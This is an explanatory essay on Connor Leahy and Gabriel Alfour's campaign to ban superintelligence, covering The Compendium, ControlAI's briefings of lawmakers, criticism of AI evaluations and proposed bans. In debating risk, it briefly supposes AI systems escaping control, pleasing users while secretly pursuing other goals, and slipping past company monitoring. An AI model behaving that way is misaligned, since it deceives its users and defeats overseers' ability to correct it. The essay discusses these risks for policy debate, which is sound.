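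Leahy blames the system more than the people in it. Anyone worried enough to stop building AGI leaves the company, and someone less worried takes the job. So he gives little weight to an AI executive's reassurances, just as he would ignore an oil executive who doubted climate change. He thinks the companies also copy the tobacco industry by calling for more studies and committees while they carry on. In his view, a chief executive who really felt trapped in a race would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper and beg for help.

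Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the debate differently, into people who fear catastrophe, accelerationists, and scholars concerned with present-day harms and inequality. This last group hardly appears in the Compendium's scheme, which covers only the people racing to build AGI. The Compendium's table also sorts people by motive, which can't show whether their views are correct. A utopist might still be right about how to make AI safe.

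The Compendium's evidence against the companies is uneven. It accused Anthropic of contradicting itself by releasing its model Claude after writing that it did not want to speed up AI progress. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic said it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it only once the gap with other public models had narrowed. The same reader objected to the description of company safety policies as reactive, since these policies specify in advance which abilities will trigger which safeguards. The Compendium made a stronger point when it complained that a company can rewrite its own policy and no government enforces it, and the reader agreed that the lack of enforcement was bad.

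AI companies often say that they must race because China will. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry's biggest firms promote this idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Leahy answers that racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. He rejects the common description of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his view, if China builds AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner.

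That conclusion depends on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Suppose an American official values a world led by the United States at 1, a world led by China at 0.5 and extinction at 0. China is racing, and there is a 20% chance that its AI kills everyone. Staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Joining gives the United States an even chance of winning, so survival is worth 0.75 on average, but the extra haste raises the risk to 40%. Joining is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the official should favor racing. If haste raises the risk to 50%, joining is worth only 0.375 and the official should favor staying out. Leahy puts the risk close to 100% either way, which makes both choices worth almost nothing. His reply to the China argument therefore depends on his claim that nobody can control AGI. Someone who thinks the risk is lower could still oppose racing, but would have to show how much joining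 the race raises it.

### 6. Citizens must therefore act

Leahy and colleagues want humanity to reject the belief that building AGI is the great task of the age, and to create global institutions mature enough to manage such technology. Leahy does not rule out ever building it. He told the Future of Life Institute that humanity should decide democratically, and that it would be close to evil for him or any company to decide for everyone else.

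The Compendium then gave readers modest advice, mainly to speak publicly about the danger, talk to friends and family, and get involved in civic life. One sympathetic reader found it odd to call AI the most important issue in the world and then recommend posting on Twitter, and questioned whether anyone should leave a good technical job for that. The reader wanted more ambitious examples, such as the researchers who had left technical work to brief policymakers.

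One of the authors replied that they had cut a closing section on how civic actions would together prevent extinction, because they could not make it convincing before their deadline. This was an important omission, since the rest of the document leads up to that question. The author said they had written mainly for newcomers, invited more experienced people to get in touch, and wanted the next version to suggest bigger projects. The same reader had asked what people already working in government should do. The author called joining government "good and necessary", with some caveats, but spoke only for himself because his co-authors held different views on governance.

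The tone divided readers too. One objected to a line about evil triumphing when good people do nothing, saying it implied that AI developers meant to cause harm. The authors answered that they had deliberately made the prologue adversarial, unlike the rest, and would wait to see whether it put people off. Another reader advised them to admit early on how crazy the idea of extinction sounds to most people. One author resisted, saying the hedging would make them seem less certain than they were.

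The harshest critic predicted that *The Compendium* would change nobody's mind, however well written it was, arguing that the public had heard about AI risk and didn't find it compelling. By contrast, the campaign group PauseAI recommends it in *Learn why AI safety matters* as a "highly comprehensive bundle of knowledge".

The critic was wrong about how much the public already knew. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, prompted the panic. Many people evidently did care once they heard, but it took an insider's resignation to reach them, and they still have to persuade lawmakers to act.

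## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence

*The Compendium* left open how civic action would prevent extinction. ControlAI tries to answer that question with its Direct Institutional Plan, which is to brief lawmakers in person about the risk and ask them to support a prohibition. Leahy and Alfour had been arguing for a halt since 2023, at first to other people who worried about AI.

### The moratorium essay of 2023

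In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour described a conversation they kept having with safety researchers, investors and politicians. The other person agreed that it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but thought this was infeasible and publicly backed something milder to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when each statement was true, because it predictably misled listeners about what the speaker believed. They thought it also kept a halt off the agenda. They told people who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of policies that count as respectable, that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

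Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a kind of company safety policy that *The Compendium* later criticised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used such policies to present a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, Paul Christiano's research organisation, called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, to announce that a sane world would stop all AGI progress, and that without a stop there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

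Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he thought this would be costly and politically difficult, and would need clearer evidence of danger. Another researcher roughly estimated the chance of catastrophe at 35%, falling to 25% if the American president ordered a pause in scaling in 2024, to 5% under a good regulator enforcing something like the scaling policies, and to 3% if the whole world stopped AI progress, including chip production, for ten years or more. By those estimates, the regulator would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points and the worldwide pause by 32, so someone who campaigns for a regulator need not be hiding anything. But the 5% estimate depends on the regulator stopping the companies in time. A reader doubted that it would, since without objective tests agreed in advance a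 company can always say that stopping alone would be pointless.

The accusation fits some policy advisers better. One commenter who had interviewed such advisers believed that many argued for regulation by citing AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, but left out an AI takeover, which they feared more. They also worried that blunt newcomers would discredit the subject in Washington. The commenter did not consider the omission lying, but found it sad that nearly everyone in a position to warn the government might choose not to.

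In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour addressed the objection that lies of omission are not lies. One critic had pointed out that witnesses in court must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be redundant if leaving things out were lying. But the oath can also support Leahy and Alfour's position. Courts require more than ordinary honesty because so much depends on the answer, and the two wanted the same standard for "grave matters".

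Readers objected most to the phrase "lying for personal gain". Someone who seeks influence to prevent a catastrophe may be mistaken or overconfident, but most people would not call that personal gain. Another critic was happy for experts to say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but did not want them pressed to endorse a general pause. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying warming was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

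### Leahy's case against "safe" superintelligence

Many people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous want somebody responsible to build a safe one. Some imagine an "aligned" system, an autonomous and godlike agent that would be safe because of what it loves, while others imagine one its makers can control. Leahy replied to them in 2026 with *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He thinks that almost all of these proposals are unworkable, and that the attempt is immoral because anyone who builds such a system without the world's agreement is threatening everybody else with violent conquest.

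His main argument doesn't depend on either objection. Suppose a research group has a plan that would produce a controllable superintelligence. To carry it out, the group must learn a great deal about how intelligence works. It will also learn how to build an uncontrolled system, because that is far easier and comes out of the same research. An accident in the laboratory could then lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence, as could an employee who leaves to start a rival project.

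The group could avoid this if it had absolute secrecy and control, or if its method were so unusual that it wouldn't help anyone build the unsafe kind. Leahy knows of no project with an answer to the problem. He concludes that a global ban with powerful enforcement has to come before any work on a safe version. Conjecture used the same reasoning when it proposed a multinational consortium in 2023.

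One reader disputed that unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, arguing that developers have to make AI follow instructions for it to be useful, and so have to solve much of the safety problem along the way. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5 vastly more useful than GPT-3, the reader said, although it was not vastly more intelligent. This is a fair account of chatbots, because users notice when a chatbot ignores instructions. But customers would also pay for a system clever enough to please them while it pursued something else, so the argument is less reassuring about such a system.

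A researcher at one of the leading AI companies, citing *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), objected instead that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as safe ones had far more computing power. If safe systems had 99% of the world's AI chips and an unsafe one had 1%, the safe systems could devote a fifth of their chips to defence and would have about 20 defending chips for each of the attacker's. That would be enough if stopping an attack took ten times as much computing power as launching it, but not if it took a hundred times as much. Other commenters gave the example of smallpox, which a system with little computing power might still help someone obtain and release.

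They also pointed out that the unsafe system might be the company's newest model, running on the company's chips. The researcher answered that his company monitored its internal use of AI and would publish more evaluations as the stakes rose. He saw little use in debating an outside expert who did not know the company's internal arrangements. That may be true, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

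An older argument against a halt is that it would hurt safety research. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and that alignment research was poor before GPT-3 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Leahy made much the same point in 2021 when he defended EleutherAI's open models. The argument is weaker now that researchers have powerful models to work on. One commenter on Leahy's essay would have liked 30 years of alignment work on systems at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos before anyone went further.

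### How the Direct Institutional Plan works

Alfour, who originated the plan, explained it in February 2026 in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*. He divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them, and helping them act. ControlAI's staff first send a lawmaker an unsolicited email, then brief them in person. The evidence Alfour uses most is a one-sentence statement from 2023, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Finally, ControlAI asks for the lawmaker's public support and looks for something that particular lawmaker can do, since most have little power on their own.

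ControlAI first ran short campaigns to raise money, on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union's AI Act, and deepfakes. By Alfour's count, it later briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its superintelligence campaign, although policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium.

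Alfour's "Spectre" is what he sees as a habit of inventing clever alternatives to telling people plainly about the risk of extinction. For example, a worried programmer might join a company's safety team, or a donor might fund a think tank that seldom mentions the risk. Alfour thinks each choice is easy to defend, but that together they left the public and lawmakers uninformed for ten years while the companies got ahead.

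A commenter found that only 35 of the listed supporters were members of the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. He looked up five of the 35 at random, and only one, Ben Lake, seemed to have spoken about superintelligence. A parliamentary motion on another AI subject had attracted 33 MPs that month. On the two debates, he noted that the Lords discuss five to ten subjects every working day. Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. The numbers do show that, but they are weaker evidence for his larger claim that other safety organisations should work as ControlAI does, because signing requires little of an MP.

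Another commenter said that information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that lawmakers would have to be convinced to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Alfour said he wanted a series of increasingly difficult public actions that anyone could verify.

A critic also later called ControlAI's deepfakes campaign misleading and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Hiding that aim would have contradicted an essay against hidden motives that Alfour had co-written. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and asked which passages had exaggerated the harm.

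By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign. Alfour had predicted in February that support would snowball. In Britain, roughly 13 more lawmakers added their names over the next six months, after 112 had done so in little more than a year, though by then ControlAI was also working in other countries and had begun to concentrate on action.

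Leahy has also made the case in person, at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and in testimony to Canada's House of Commons. In interviews in 2026 he cited an incident at OpenAI that July as a reason for concern.

### The dispute over evaluations

In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Alfour criticized AI evaluations, which he regards as the AI safety community's flagship project. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Alfour opposes giving this work more money or attention, and thinks it may be best to stop it.

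Alfour started from Apollo's own explanation of how its work would help, which assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action when an audit found something worrying. He wrote that no such regulation existed and he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. He also applied *The Compendium*'s complaint about the burden of proof to evaluators, because their approach let a company continue until somebody showed that a particular model was dangerous.

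Finally, he argues that the evaluators aren't independent. The companies decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and insiders told him they couldn't criticise a company publicly without losing that access. METR's chief executive had said in an interview that its early work did not amount to "meaningful oversight", partly because of confidentiality agreements. Many senior evaluators used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

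A critic answered that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped pass them. He compared AI with medicines. The United States did not make drug companies prove their products worked until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker laws, and the later rules depended on institutions that already existed. People also move between Wall Street and its regulators, because few others understand finance. He agreed that fear of losing access was a real problem. Alfour is right that a test has little force if a company can ignore the result. But the regime he prefers would need people who can tell whether a laboratory is getting close to superintelligence, and evaluators are the obvious candidates.

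In comments on other posts, Alfour made a further argument that would apply even to an independent evaluator. He wrote that an evaluator who fails to draw out everything a model can do creates false confidence, while one who succeeds does the companies' development work for them in public. He also criticizes safety researchers who join AI companies hoping to make them more careful. The more of them are willing to take such jobs, the fewer safety concessions a company has to offer to hire one. But a company that can't hire them may build the same model with less careful staff, which is what Leahy expects to happen when worried people leave.

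### A ban without the superpowers

A national ban cannot stop another country from building superintelligence. Alfour has written that a single Western country could once have led the fight against it, but that he can hardly imagine this now. He therefore worked with colleagues at Conjecture and ControlAI to design a coalition of middle powers, countries that can neither win the race nor stop it alone. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, predicts that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power would then have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

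*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes the alternative, an agreement whose members would restrict exports of AI chips and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter controls and sanctions, then with embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, membership would become more valuable, until each superpower could do the other serious damage by joining.

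The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The population threshold is harder to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together easily pass the economic threshold but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil, to join.

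In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what a global prohibition would take, but thinks these requirements show that it can't be done. He argues that every member would be tempted to defect, and that governments short of money would have to sacrifice their own interests for a global mission while the United States retaliated. He adds that such proposals make American politicians suspicious of AI safety in general. He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI and cope with its economic effects.

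The coalition's designers accept that economic pressure may fail if a superpower believes it is close to winning, so they included self-defence. They hope sanctions would at least slow the race while members prepared stronger measures. Including self-defence makes the plan a more credible deterrent but also more dangerous, since a mistaken judgement about a secret laboratory could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also discusses whether anyone could verify a ban and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Similar obstacles defeated plans for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

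In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour recommend that the United States seek an international prohibition of superintelligence with mutual inspection, which would begin only when enough countries had joined. They oppose both deregulation and a ban on new American data centres. Under such a ban, companies could still build abroad or improve their algorithms. Training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73, so existing data centres will be able to run much stronger systems.

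They think any country would be wise to ban superintelligence, even if no other country did. They want international rules for the "precursors" to superintelligence, the chips, techniques and existing models that lead to it, because a country that gave these up alone would lose military and economic power.

### The British and American bills

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. It was the first American bill to propose banning the development of superintelligence.

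How much such a law forbids depends on how it defines superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour describe Claude Mythos as already superhuman at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A law that covered any AI better than people at one important task would ban Mythos, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. ControlAI publicly defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Mythos would remain legal under that definition because it is not more powerful than a nation.

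The narrower definition would still allow useful tools, but a regulator might not know that a system met it until someone had built the system, and ControlAI believes nobody could control it by then. A workable ban therefore has to restrict some systems that are not yet superintelligent, and the disagreement is about which ones.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice much of the good that advanced AI could do. Leahy and Alfour accept that existing AI is valuable, citing its uses in biology, mathematics and software, and would keep it under regulation. But they also suggest sanctions against countries that automate too much of their economy, so their plan would limit more than superintelligence. They accept these losses because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at a few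 per cent, and expects the same technology to cure diseases, could reasonably disagree.

Amodei now accepts much more government control than he did when Leahy and Alfour criticised him in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. His plan would give evaluators the legal backing that Alfour complained they lacked. It would not reverse the burden of proof, because development would continue unless the government found a reason to stop it. The wait would be useful only if researchers could find and fix problems within 90 days.

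Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Few British bills pass without the government's support, and the 35 MPs who had backed ControlAI's campaign by early 2026 were far short of a majority. In Washington, Republicans control both chambers, while Casar is a Democrat and Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
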